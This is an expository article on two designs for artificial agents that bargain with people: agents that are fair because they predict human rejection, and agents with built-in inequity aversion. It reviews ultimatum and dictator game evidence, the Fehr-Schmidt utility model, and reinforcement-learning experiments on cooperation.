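# Predicting human punishment or sharing human fairness: two designs for artificial agents that deal with people

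## The games and the human behaviour behind the question

An artificial agent that bargains with people, or divides something with them, can treat them fairly for two different reasons. Suppose an agent has 100 dollars to split with a stranger, who may refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. An anticipating agent values only its own payoff, and offers 40 dollars because it predicts that the stranger would probably refuse much less. An inequity-averse agent also offers 40 dollars, but it does so because its designers gave it a utility (the quantity it acts to maximise) that falls when the two shares are unequal, whether or not anyone can refuse. At a 60–40 split, another dollar for itself would not make up for the wider gap. The question is what difference the agent's reason makes when the stranger gets 40 dollars either way.

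Economists encountered the same puzzle about people long before anyone built such agents, and they have mostly studied it with two simple games.

### The ultimatum game

The split just described is an ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. Both receive the proposed shares if the responder accepts, and nothing if the responder rejects. In the standard laboratory version, the players are anonymous, the money is real, and there is only one offer and one reply.

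The textbook solution uses backward induction, which means starting at the last move and working back. The responder moves last. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it means getting nothing. The proposer can predict this, and so keeps the most by offering the smallest positive amount. If offers must be in whole dollars, the predicted split is 99 dollars for the proposer and 1 for the responder.

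The argument assumes that both players care only about their own money and that the proposer is confident the responder does. A selfish proposer who lacks that confidence has no reason to offer 1 dollar.

People do not play the textbook solution. In the first ultimatum experiment, published by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982, proposers offered 36.7 per cent of the money on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 per cent, and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers. These are averages of averages, since most of the studies did not report how widely individual offers varied. The results also differ a good deal from one another. The average offer was 26 per cent among 21 participants in Peru and 51 per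 cent among 11 in Japan.

Small stakes do not explain much, even though the median sum in that collection was only 10 US dollars. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that the offered share drops by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest sums (a tiny fraction of one per cent of a country's yearly income per head) and the largest (17.6 per cent of it), although responders reject less often when more money is on the table. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies that varied the sum, found almost no effect on ultimatum offers.

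A rejection rate of 16 per cent reflects the proposers' caution as well as the responders' standards, because proposers seldom make the offers that responders most dislike. Rejection rates for each size of offer are more informative. CORE Econ's online textbook chapter *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* gives these rates for farmers in Kenya and students in the United States, using data that Henrich and colleagues published in 2006.

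| Share offered | Kenyan farmers who reject | US students who reject |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 40% |
| 20% | 90% | 35% |
| 30% | 48% | 15% |
| 40% | 4% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

(The chapter's text and charts differ from this table by a few points in places.)

A proposer who cares only about money and has 100 dollars to split with a farmer does best by offering 40. That offer earns 60 dollars with a probability of 96 per cent, or 57.60 on average. An offer of 50 is always accepted and earns 50 dollars, while an offer of 30 earns 70 dollars only about half the time, or 36.40 on average. Half of the farmers offered exactly 40. Among the students, the best offer is 30, which earns 59.50 on average, and it was also their most common offer.

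So the most popular offer in each group was the one a purely self-interested proposer would make, given how that group's responders behave, but the proposers were not necessarily selfish. As CORE Econ points out, the experimenters drew proposers and responders at random from the same population, and the responders were clearly not maximising their money. Offers near one half could equally reflect the proposers' own dislike of inequality. Oosterbeek and colleagues report the common reading, which goes back to the economist Richard Thaler, that proposers have some taste for fairness and also expect small offers to fail. As with the two agents, a taste for fairness and an expectation of rejection can lead to the same offer.

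### Rejection as costly punishment

A responder who rejects 10 dollars out of 100 gives up 10 dollars and takes 90 away from the proposer. Economists call this costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce the payoff of someone who behaved unfairly. In an example from *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021), a responder refuses 1 euro out of 10 but would have accepted 2. The responder loses 1 euro, and the proposer loses the 8 euros they would have kept by offering 2.

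Confusion does not seem to explain why responders reject low offers. It is a plausible explanation because refusing a very small offer loses little money, and people often make mistakes when little money is at stake. Akdeniz and van Veelen worked out what it predicts, using models in which players want only money but choose with some noise. The lowest offer that a responder will accept should most often be zero, with higher thresholds progressively rarer. The thresholds that people state in experiments do not follow that pattern. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners, and found that responders became more likely to reject low offers as they gained experience. Confused people who were learning to make money would have become less likely to reject them.

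Responders seem to notice more than the size of the offer. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) had enough classroom data to show that responders accept an equal split more often, and more quickly, than a slightly unequal one. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly rejected offers of more than half. CORE Econ suggests that they may dislike inequality even in their own favour, or may be reluctant to incur the social debt that comes with a large gift.

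Responders' decisions also depend on whether a rejection is sure to punish the proposer. In one variant of the game, a proposer makes the same offer to two responders, and the deal goes through if either accepts. A responder who rejects still gives up the money but cannot be sure that the proposer will lose anything. Fewer responders reject under these rules. The average accepted offer was 26 per cent with two responders, compared with 43 per cent with one.

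### The dictator game

The dictator game removes the right to reject an offer. One player, the dictator, divides the money, and the other gets whatever the dictator leaves. The game requires almost no backward induction, since a dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it.

Human dictators give away about 28 per cent of the money on average, according to *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), the standard meta-analysis. Some 64 per cent of them gave something. The mean agrees reasonably well with a separate collection of studies, *Social preferences across different populations*, which assembled 144 results from the dictator game and 96 from the ultimatum game under matching rules. Its simple average for dictators is 25.3 per cent and its statistical estimate is 30.6 per cent. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found that dictators give less if the rules also let them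 take money from the other player.

In the same comparison, ultimatum offers average 41.5 per cent, about 16 points above the simple average for dictators. The two averages come from different people in different studies, so they are not enough to show that the dictator's gift reflects fairness and the remainder reflects fear of rejection. Experiments that try to separate these motives need tighter controls. The gap also varies between countries. *Social preferences across different populations* estimates it at about 6 points in the least developed country in its data, too small to distinguish from zero, and at nearly 18 points in the most developed.

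### Rewards, policies and training without punishment

Applying the question to machines requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. The reward is the number that training tries to increase. Extrinsic reward is the payoff from the environment, such as 60 for a proposer who keeps 60 dollars. Intrinsic reward is a term that the designer adds to represent a motive, such as a penalty that grows with the gap between the two shares. An inequity-averse agent trained in this way depends on the penalty, but an anticipating agent doesn't need it. Training produces a policy, the rule (usually a trained network) that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Different rewards can produce the same policy over the situations that come up in training, as in the 100-dollar example, where both agents offer 40.

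An agent that is meant to anticipate rejection has to meet some in training, and a common training method may not provide it. Suppose that an agent learns by self-play, playing both roles against copies of itself, and that its only reward is money. Early on its choices are close to random, so the responding copy rejects some offers. Rejecting an offer earns it nothing, while accepting would have earned something, so training makes rejection less likely. As rejections become rare, low offers become safe, and training moves the proposing copy towards them. The agent ends up close to the textbook solution without having met a responder that would knowingly continue to give up money to punish, because the rejections it met were errors that training then removed.

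Experiments support this, at least in simple settings. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), two agents learned to split 10 dollars, with each agent's own share as its reward. The proposer learned to make unfair offers and the responder learned to accept anything. The experimenters then used demonstrations from a language model to train a different responder that rejects unbalanced splits, and the agents settled on a split of around 50:50. Similarly, *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) notes that when players imitate those who earn more, the population often evolves towards offering nothing and accepting everything.

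An agent trained by self-play may never meet punishment, but this depends partly on whether proposers can learn about individual responders. Akdeniz and van Veelen discuss models in which proposers can find out how low an offer a particular responder will accept. Responders known to reject low offers then receive better ones, so they can benefit from being that type. Self-play with memory or reputations could in principle preserve rejection for the same reason, but nothing preserves it when partners are anonymous and play a single round.

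Strategies that work between copies of the same agent can also fail with other partners. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), a language model practised a negotiation game against itself under a strictly competitive objective. It reached valid agreements with itself increasingly often, but its strategy did not carry over to humans or to GPT-4, a different language model.

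### Four questions for the comparison

The clearest difference between the two agents should appear when punishment is removed. Suppose the stranger in the opening example can no longer refuse, or that refusing no longer hurts the agent. Does either agent still offer 40 dollars, and if so, why?

Conditions can change less drastically. An agent that learned its offers among people like the Kenyan farmers may later meet people like the students, face larger sums or deal with other machines. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six language models as proposers, five of them small enough to run on a notebook computer, and found mean offers ranging from 7.5 to 67.9 per cent of the money. Most of the models also changed their offers with the sum at stake, and all of them treated human and artificial players differently. For each of the two designs, the question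 is which parts of its fair behaviour survive such a change, and who is worse off when a part does not.

Some partners adapt on purpose. Someone who works out why an agent makes fair offers may be able to use that knowledge, for instance by threatening to reject any offer below 60 dollars or by pretending to be worse off than they are. How much could such a person gain at each agent's expense?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, play the dictator game. It gave away 46.4 per cent on average, whereas people give about 28 per cent. The researchers point out that an altruistic choice in one game could come from a general pattern for social decisions or merely from cues in that setting. An agent that anticipates punishment and an agent with a built-in penalty for inequality both produce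 outcomes that look fair, but those outcomes don't show whether either agent is doing more than imitating fairness.

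## An agent that is fair because it predicts rejection

An anticipating agent chooses its offer from its own payoff and a prediction about the other player. Write s for the share it offers, so that it keeps 1 − s if the responder accepts. The acceptance curve, F(s), gives the probability that the responder accepts a share of s. A rejected offer earns nothing, so the agent's expected payoff is

(1 − s) × F(s)

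and the agent offers whatever share makes this product largest.

Suppose the chance of acceptance rises in a straight line, F(s) = 2.5s, up to a share of 0.4, and everyone accepts 0.4 or more. An offer of 0.2 succeeds half the time and earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average. An offer of 0.3 earns 0.525 on average, and an offer of 0.4 always succeeds and earns 0.6. Up to 0.4, a larger offer raises the chance of a deal by enough to outweigh the money given away. The agent offers no more than 0.4 because the deal is already certain at that point and a larger offer would leave it with less, such as 0.5 from an equal split.

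The agent offers a near-equal split only when responders' standards make that the best offer, because the product it maximizes contains no term for equality. If everyone accepted a share of 0.1, the same agent would offer 0.1. If responders were so demanding that F(s) = s², it would offer two thirds and keep one third.

The agent's best offer also depends on what it gets if the deal fails. If that amount is d, its expected payoff becomes (1 − s)F(s) + d(1 − F(s)). With d = 0.4 and the same responders as in the worked example, the best offer drops to 0.3, which earns 0.625 on average, compared with 0.6 for the old offer. The agent offers less because it loses less when a responder rejects the offer.

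### What the agent has to learn

The agent needs data on rejections, and an accepted offer provides very little. If a responder accepts 40 dollars out of 100, the agent learns only that this person's minimum is 40 or lower. Records of past human games help less than their size suggests, because people seldom make offers low enough to show where the acceptance rate drops sharply.

It also needs a model of how rejections vary, since responders differ and the same responder may behave differently when circumstances change. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, found that fairness affects outcomes less when players know less, so a curve fitted to fully informed responders may not suit others. The agents may also change how people respond. In the simulations in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, adding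 artificial players to a population that learns by imitation could shift people's standards of fairness towards quite different equilibria.

Finally, the agent has to explore, and it loses some deals by doing so. An agent that always offers half, and always succeeds, never finds out that 40 per cent would have been enough. In the worked example, each experimental offer of 0.2 earns the agent, on average, 0.2 of the whole sum less than the best offer would. An agent that avoids these losses may settle on a strategy too early. Freeborn (2023), in *Efficiency and fairness trade-offs in two player bargaining games*, describes learners that get stuck in "traps", strategies that past success has reinforced so heavily that the learners stop finding better or fairer ones.

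### An agent trained on past games

*Learning Social Preferences in Games* (Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2004) is the clearest early example. It uses Colored Trails, a board game in which players spend coloured tiles to move towards a goal and can trade tiles with each other. One player proposes a trade and the other accepts or rejects it, with no counter-offer. After a rejection, both players keep the tiles they started with, so this is an ultimatum game in which each side has a fallback.

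The researchers first recorded 192 games among 32 people. They used these games to fit a model of the responder, which evaluates any proposed trade using four quantities: the responder's own gain, the two players' joint gain, how far ahead of the proposer the responder would finish, and how much more the responder would gain than the proposer. The weighted sum of these quantities is u, and the predicted probability of acceptance is 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This probability is one half when u is zero and approaches one as u grows. Using a probability allows for people who sometimes act against their own preferences.

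The researchers used two types of responder, each with its own weights, because one set for everybody would have fitted many people badly and a separate set for each person would have required many games with that person. Both types put the most weight on joint gain. They differed mainly in whether they minded falling behind in the final score or in the gains from the trade.

The agent then proposed the trade with the highest expected score for itself. In the evaluation, ten new people played 21 games. In each game, four proposers started from the same position, each with a human responder.

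| Proposer | Total reward | Accepted | Rejected | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the learned model | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Humans | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining agent | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Equilibrium agent | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The most useful comparison is with the equilibrium agent, which also aimed only to maximize its own score but assumed that responders would accept any trade that left them no worse off. The learned model of acceptance accounts for the difference between the two agents. (The Nash bargaining agent instead proposed the trade with the largest product of the two players' utilities.) The learning agent's lead over the human proposers is less certain, because it was significant only at p < 0.1 in a small sample.

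The agent also had five offers rejected, while the humans had one. An agent that maximises its expected payoff will make riskier offers, even if quite a few are rejected, as long as the accepted ones pay well enough.

Two trades show that the fairness of the agent with the learned model had little to do with valuing fairness. In one game, the proposer would have finished with 75 points and the responder with 150 without a deal. The equilibrium agent proposed a trade leading to 180 and 155, and the responder rejected it despite standing to gain 5 points. The agent with the learned model proposed 170 each, as the human proposer did, and the responder accepted. In another game, the fallback scores were 45 and 170. The agent with the learned model asked the responder to give up 20 points so that the agent could gain 25, and the responder agreed. The training data contained only one acceptance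 of this kind, yet the agent made such requests four times in the evaluation and people consistently accepted.

Gal and colleagues led the responders to believe that they were always playing against humans, because they expected people to behave differently if they knew that some proposers were machines. The results therefore don't show how well the agent would do with people who know it is a machine.

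### Learning near the edge

An agent without past games to study has to learn while it bargains. Katz and Kraus (2006) considered this problem for ultimatum games, sealed-bid auctions and pricing in *Efficient Agents for Cliff-Edge Environments with a Large Set of Decision Options*. In all of these, asking for slightly more brings in slightly more, until the deal falls through. Katz and Kraus compare the bargainer to someone who walks towards a cliff edge for a better view.

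Offering too little can lose the agent far more than offering too much. Against a responder whose minimum is 40 out of 100, an offer of 41 gives away 1 more than necessary, but an offer of 39 is rejected and loses the agent the 60 it could have kept. Suppose the agent knows only that the minimum lies between 30 and 50, with every value equally likely. Its best offer is then 50, even though the average minimum is 40. If it later learned that the minimum was exactly 40, it would cut its offer to 40. So some of an anticipating agent's generosity can be a precaution against rejection when it is unsure of the minimum, and better data can make it less generous.

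With many responders, the edge is less sharp because their minimums differ, but it is still hard to locate. Suppose one person in twenty rejects an offer of 38. An agent that made this offer twenty times would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no rejections.

With 101 possible offers and only a few dozen responders, the agent can't practically test every offer enough times to learn the curve. A standard shortcut assumes that people who accept an offer would also accept a better one. When someone accepts 40, the agent also records a success for every higher offer, and when someone rejects 40, it also records a failure for every lower offer. This speeds up learning but favours offers that are too generous, because every success at a lower offer also counts as a success for them.

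Katz and Kraus corrected for this by making the agent slightly greedy in what it infers. After a success, it also gives credit to offers up to 15 points lower, and after a failure, it also marks down offers up to 10 points higher. If its first offer is 70 and the responder accepts, its next offer is 55, and it keeps lowering its offers until somebody refuses. Both margins shrink as the agent gains experience.

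To test the method, the researchers asked students at Bar-Ilan University to respond to a series of proposals and worked out the smallest amount each would accept. Each algorithm then played against the 28 usable minimums in 200 random orders, meeting each minimum once per order. The new agent earned 43.28 out of 100 on average, and five existing algorithms, which the researchers had adapted to the task, earned between 35.55 and 41.30. On a different series of responders, the agent earned 52.59 and thirteen human proposers averaged 49.56. That comparison used only one ordering, so the researchers could not test the difference statistically. In both comparisons the responders were recorded minimums, which could not react to the agent.

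The agent had no concept of fairness but still had to deal with its responders' sense of it. The researchers never told it which game it was playing, and it used the same settings for auctions as for the ultimatum game. It also played a variant in which a responder who rejects still keeps the offered share and only the proposer loses out. It earned 39.24 in this variant, a little less than in the ordinary game, and every other algorithm also earned less. That is what one would expect if people ask for more when rejecting costs them nothing.

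The edge can also break the learning rule. In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) used a learner that keeps a bell curve over possible demands. In each round it tries the centre of the curve and one random draw from it, then moves the centre towards whichever did better. Near the edge, one demand may earn almost the maximum while the other earns nothing, and the rule turns this difference into an enormous step. The researchers saw the centre jump to around minus one million when the sum to divide was 100. If both demands fail, both earn zero, so the rewards don't show which way to move the centre. They fixed the first problem by limiting the size of each step, and the second by treating the smaller of two failed demands as the better one.

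Their learner did not need these repairs in the two-player ultimatum game. The responder always rejected offers below about 27 out of 100, and the learner kept 72.3 on average, close to the best possible 72.7. When the responder could not reject offers, the learner took all 100. But in a related game, where two learners make demands at the same time and both get nothing if the demands add up to too much, the learners failed in every run without the repairs and succeeded in every run with them.

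This learner is only approximately an anticipating agent, because its utility included a mild dislike of being ahead. The dislike was too weak to change its choice, since every extra unit it kept still raised its utility by 0.4. When de Jong and colleagues made the dislike strong enough, the learner gave away half whether or not the responder could reject.

### More recent attempts

An agent can practise on simulated people so that fewer of its deals with real people fail. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), reinforcement learners played against a cognitive model of a human responder and learned to adjust their behaviour to the responder's simulated emotional state. The language-model demonstrations in the previous section serve a similar purpose, since they produced a responder that rejects unbalanced splits. In both cases, the agent can predict real people only as accurately as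 the simulation represents them.

The theory of such learning is still developing. Liebman and Fish (2025) studied no-regret algorithms, which over time do about as well as if they had always made the single choice that turned out best. They point out that earlier proofs of convergence to equilibrium relied on properties that even the ultimatum game lacks.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to unfair offers, so a designer might rely on one instead of estimating the chance of rejection. Araujo and Uhlig found that a large fraction of the explanations their six models gave for their offers treated rejection as the main danger and recommended generosity to avoid it. One model, Mistral, suggested keeping 1 dollar out of 10 to make acceptance likely. An agent designed to predict rejection would estimate how much offering the ninth dollar raises the chance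 of acceptance, but the models mostly didn't. When they played on their own behalf against another AI, they gave up between 8 and 96 per cent of the payoff available to them, assuming that the responder's minimum matched the average minimum the same model stated when it played that role. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models are trying to secure agreement more than to maximise the proposer's payoff. They also warn that a model's stated reasons do not reliably show how it arrived at an offer.

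### Retaliation after the deal

Rejection is the most immediate way to punish an unfair offer, but people can also punish it later. A customer may accept a poor deal today and never come back, or may warn other people. An agent that values its future payoffs has to predict these reactions too, and doing so can keep it fair even when nobody can reject its offers.

Suppose a partner will accept 30 dollars out of 100 but then refuse to deal with the agent again, while an offer of 40 keeps the relationship going. The lower offer earns the agent 70 dollars once. The higher offer earns it 60 dollars now and 60 more each time the two meet again. If the chance of another meeting after each deal is p, always offering 40 earns an expected total of 60/(1 − p), which is more than 70 whenever p is above one seventh. This reason to be fair disappears in a round that the agent knows is the last.

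Prediction becomes harder when an agent meets the same person repeatedly, because each offer changes how that person will behave later. Katz and Kraus's agent met each person only once, and they acknowledged that for repeated meetings it would need a model of each opponent as well as of the population. In *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation* (2007), Gal and Pfeffer built a model for repeated rounds in which people reward or punish the other player's past actions and also consider how their own actions will affect later rounds. Including both kinds of reasoning significantly improved the model's predictions. Peled, Gal and Kraus designed an agent that negotiates with people over several rounds, in games where each side can first choose whether to reveal private information.

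In simulations, losing a partner may be a more reliable punishment than losing a reputation. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) placed learning agents in a network and let them cut ties with partners who treated them badly. This greatly helped the population agree on a common division. Reputation had no convincing benefit when agents could choose any division, although earlier work with only two strategies had found that it promoted cooperation.

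### The case for predicting

The main attraction of this design is that nobody has to decide what fairness is. Katz and Kraus's agent needed only the record of which offers had succeeded. Gal and colleagues had to list the considerations that might influence a responder, but they took the weights from people's behaviour, and their agent's goal was still its own score.

The design also adapts to different groups. With the rejection rates from the previous section, the agent would offer 40 per cent to the Kenyan farmers and 30 per cent to the American students, without anyone reprogramming its values. An agent with a fixed idea of a fair share would either lose deals with the farmers or offer the students more than they require. However, the students may not be better off with an agent that adapts, and people can teach it to offer more by rejecting offers strategically.

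A designer can also test the agent's predictions. If the model predicts that 75 per cent of people will accept an offer of 30, the designer can make that offer a hundred times and count how many people accept. Improving the model seems worthwhile. In *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) tested their agents in new trials with people and found that better models of human reasoning produced more successful agents. However, this test only works for offers that the agent makes. Once the agent has settled on 40, it gathers no new evidence about 20, so its prediction about 20 can remain wrong.

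## An agent that dislikes unequal outcomes

An agent can also be fair because its utility includes a penalty for inequality. Most designs of this kind borrow a formula that economists wrote to describe people. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) wanted to explain why people exploit a strong bargaining position in competitive markets but not when they bargain in pairs, and why people who would otherwise free-ride cooperate once the players can punish each other, even though punishing costs money. They showed that both patterns could be explained by assuming that some people care about equity and others don't, and that which type determines the outcome depends on the economic setting.

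In a game with two players, someone who receives x while the other player receives y has the utility

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The envy weight, α, is the utility a player loses for each unit by which the other player is ahead. The guilt weight, β, is the utility a player loses for each unit by which the other player is behind. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, a 60–40 split is worth 55 (60 − 0.25 × 20) to the player with 60 dollars and 30 (40 − 0.5 × 20) to the player with 40. In larger groups, each player compares their payoff with every other player's and averages the penalties.

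Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β and that β lies between 0 and 1. With a β above 1, a person who was ahead would throw money away just to reduce the lead.

### Two thresholds

Suppose the sum to divide is 1 and the proposer offers a share s of less than one half. A responder who accepts ends up 1 − 2s behind, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting is worth zero, because both players get nothing and are equal. The responder therefore rejects any share below

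α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 1, this threshold is one third. It approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so the responder always accepts an equal split. If β is below 1, the responder also accepts any offer of more than half, so the formula can't explain why some people in Papua New Guinea turned such offers down.

Now suppose that the responder can't reject. A proposer who gives away s keeps 1 − s and is 1 − 2s ahead, which is worth

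(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Each dollar the proposer gives away narrows the gap by two dollars, because one side loses a dollar and the other gains it. If β is above one half, the proposer values the smaller gap more than the dollar and keeps giving until the shares are equal. If β is below one half, the proposer gives nothing. At exactly one half, every amount from nothing up to an equal split is equally good for the proposer.

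This is why the learner that de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck built took everything when the responder could not refuse. Its mild dislike of being ahead corresponds to a β of 0.3.

Because the penalties are linear, a proposer who faces no punishment shares equally or not at all, whereas many human dictators give an amount in between. For an agent to offer 40 dollars out of 100 whether or not the stranger can refuse, its penalty must grow faster than the gap between the two shares. If the penalty is 1.25 times the square of the gap, with both shares written as fractions of the sum, the best gift is 0.4.

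### The weights people seem to have

Fehr and Schmidt chose a spread of weights to match earlier ultimatum experiments. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) give these weights in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, and the threshold formula turns each envy weight into a minimum acceptable offer.

| Envy weight | Proportion of people | Lowest share they accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any positive share |
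| 0.5 | 30% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 44% |

The last column shows the kind of acceptance curve an anticipating agent has to learn. With these responders, such an agent would offer one third, which 90 per cent of them accept, and earn 0.6 on average.

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of people give guilt a weight of 0, another 30 per cent a weight of 0.25, and 40 per cent a weight of 0.6. Only the last group would share in a dictator game, and they would give half, so the average gift would be 20 per cent of the money, somewhat less than Engel found among real players.

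Nunnari and Pozzi pooled 289 later estimates of the two weights from 40 articles. The average envy weight was 0.467, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.302 to 0.642, and the average guilt weight was 0.331, with an interval from 0.266 to 0.396. A responder with an envy weight of 0.467 rejects shares below 24 per cent. However, the estimates varied widely. About 40 per cent of the envy estimates were zero or negative, and in most studies that measured both weights, envy was no larger than guilt, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

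The estimates also depend on the task. In strategic games, where a player's earnings depend on other people's choices, the unweighted average for envy was 0.63, compared with 0.12 when one person chose between allocations. Nunnari and Pozzi take this as support for the idea that envy weights measured in strategic games partly reflect reciprocity. A responder who rejects a low offer may be reacting to the proposer's intentions as well as to the unequal split. The average for guilt was lower in strategic games, at 0.11 compared with 0.31.

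An agent given the average human weights would be more selfish than people are on average. Its guilt weight would be 0.331, and an agent with a weight below one half keeps everything in a dictator game. Human dictators give more on average because some have weights well above one half, and those with lower weights can't give less than nothing to offset those gifts.

### Groups and individuals

The best-known criticism of the model is that it has predictive power for a group as a whole but does less well for individuals. *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) found this by estimating each participant's two weights from ultimatum and dictator games, then testing the model's predictions for the same people in other games.

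Many earlier tests could not have detected this problem because, as Blanco and colleagues explain, they compared the distribution of choices across experiments with different participants. If 40 per cent of people share in one game and the model correctly predicts that 40 per cent will cooperate in another, the model looks right even if the people who share are mostly not the ones who would cooperate. Blanco and colleagues concluded that the formula seems to capture several motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person.

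One reply is that Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain how markets and groups behave, which requires knowing the mixture of types but not which type each person is. Evidence at the group level continues to support the model. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) ran a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then share the proceeds. When the experimenter doubled the first player's initial money, the rate of sharing dropped from 44.1 to 20.3 per cent, as inequity aversion predicts. Nunnari and Pozzi also found almost no correlation between the envy and guilt weights, and they interpret the two as separate traits. This defends the model as a description of populations but doesn't make it better at predicting individuals.

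The criticism matters less for an artificial agent's own behaviour, because the designer chooses the weights and can use the same ones in every game. It matters more if the designer claims that the agent behaves like a person, or wants to predict someone's choices in one game from their choices in another.

### From one decision to a thousand steps

The formula compares payoffs after a single decision. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapts it for reinforcement learning in long games. One agent there may collect a reward now and another the same amount fifty steps later, so comparing their rewards at each step would show inequality where there is hardly any.

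The researchers, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, solved this by giving each agent a running score that fades:

e(t) = γλ × e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the extrinsic reward at step t. The discount factor, γ, is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to one now, and λ controls how fast the score fades. At every step, the envy and guilt penalties are based on the differences between these scores, and the agent learns from its extrinsic reward minus the penalties. Each agent can see everyone's score.

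Five agents played two games on a grid, each learning independently and seeing only a small area around itself. In both games, collecting an apple earned a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if an agent leaves it to clear waste from the water supply. Cleaning earns nothing, and the game starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing its apple if at least three apples are nearby, and no chance if none are, so greedy agents can strip an area permanently.

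In both games an agent could also fine another, which took 1 from the punisher and 50 from the target. This is costly punishment, as in the ultimatum game, but the punisher loses much less.

Agents without any penalty for inequality failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game. Hughes and colleagues then tested guilt and envy separately. In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-driven agents eventually had two members who consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large total reward. Envy did not help in that game. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, while a single envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. That agent fined others that took too much, and the group lost a huge amount of reward to the fines.

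The researchers attribute the difference to what each game requires. In Cleanup, a guilt-driven agent can reduce its penalty most quickly by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. Fining an agent for not cleaning doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Harvest requires restraint, and the guilt penalty is a poor guide to that because it depends on the constantly changing layout of apples. A fine, however, can come just as an agent is taking too much.

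When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. They concluded that the penalties work partly by giving the agent an immediate signal about behaviour whose harmful effects would appear much later.

They also built three games modelled on the dictator game. Two agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button, which a purely selfish agent has no reason to do. In Dictate apples, the left agent started with all the apples and could send the ones it hadn't eaten to the other room. In Give apples, the left agent started with twice as many apples as the right and could add apples to the other room without reducing its own supply. In Take apples, the right agent started with half as many apples as the left and could remove all of the left agent's remaining apples without gaining any.

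Guilt-driven agents pressed the button significantly more often than the selfish baseline in the Give and Dictate games, even though pressing it in Dictate could only reduce their own supply. Envious agents pressed the button in Take, destroying the other agent's apples, although that agent had done nothing wrong and had simply started with more.

### Why a guilt weight of 0.05 need not be weak

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and reported their strongest results for an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. The envy weight is more than ten times the human average for envy, and the guilt weight is less than a sixth of the human average for guilt. A guilt weight of 0.05 is far below the threshold for sharing anything in a single decision, yet guilt-driven agents gave apples away.

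The explanation may be that the agent pays the penalty repeatedly. Suppose that a guilt-driven agent eats one apple while nobody else eats anything. Its score is 1 ahead of the others at first, then γλ ahead at the next step, then (γλ)², and so on. If the gap just fades away, the penalties add up to

β + βγλ + β(γλ)² + … = β / (1 − γλ)

Hughes and colleagues do not state the value of λ. If γλ were 0.97, for illustration, the total penalty would be 0.05/0.03, or about 1.67, which is more than the apple was worth. This sum weights later penalties the same as immediate ones. If the agent discounts later penalties using γ = 0.99, the total is still about 1.26. If the other agents soon eat apples too, the gap closes early and the penalty is smaller.

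The result depends heavily on how quickly the scores fade. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used a similar score that kept 97.5 per cent of its value at each step. At that rate, a guilt weight of 0.05 would add up to 2. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) used a guilt weight of 0.05 in its version of Harvest, but with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 the total is only 0.46. A designer who copies β = 0.05 without the fading rate may therefore build an agent several times more or less guilt-driven than the original.

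An agent with a total above 1 would also rather leave an apple uneaten than get ahead by eating it, a preference that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people. Hughes and colleagues' theoretical argument seems to need a weight that large. In their simplified model, defecting earns d in the short term and cooperating earns a smaller amount, c. A guilt-driven defector loses w times the difference between d and the group's average. Cooperating is then better only when the proportion of cooperators is above 1/w, so w must be greater than 1.

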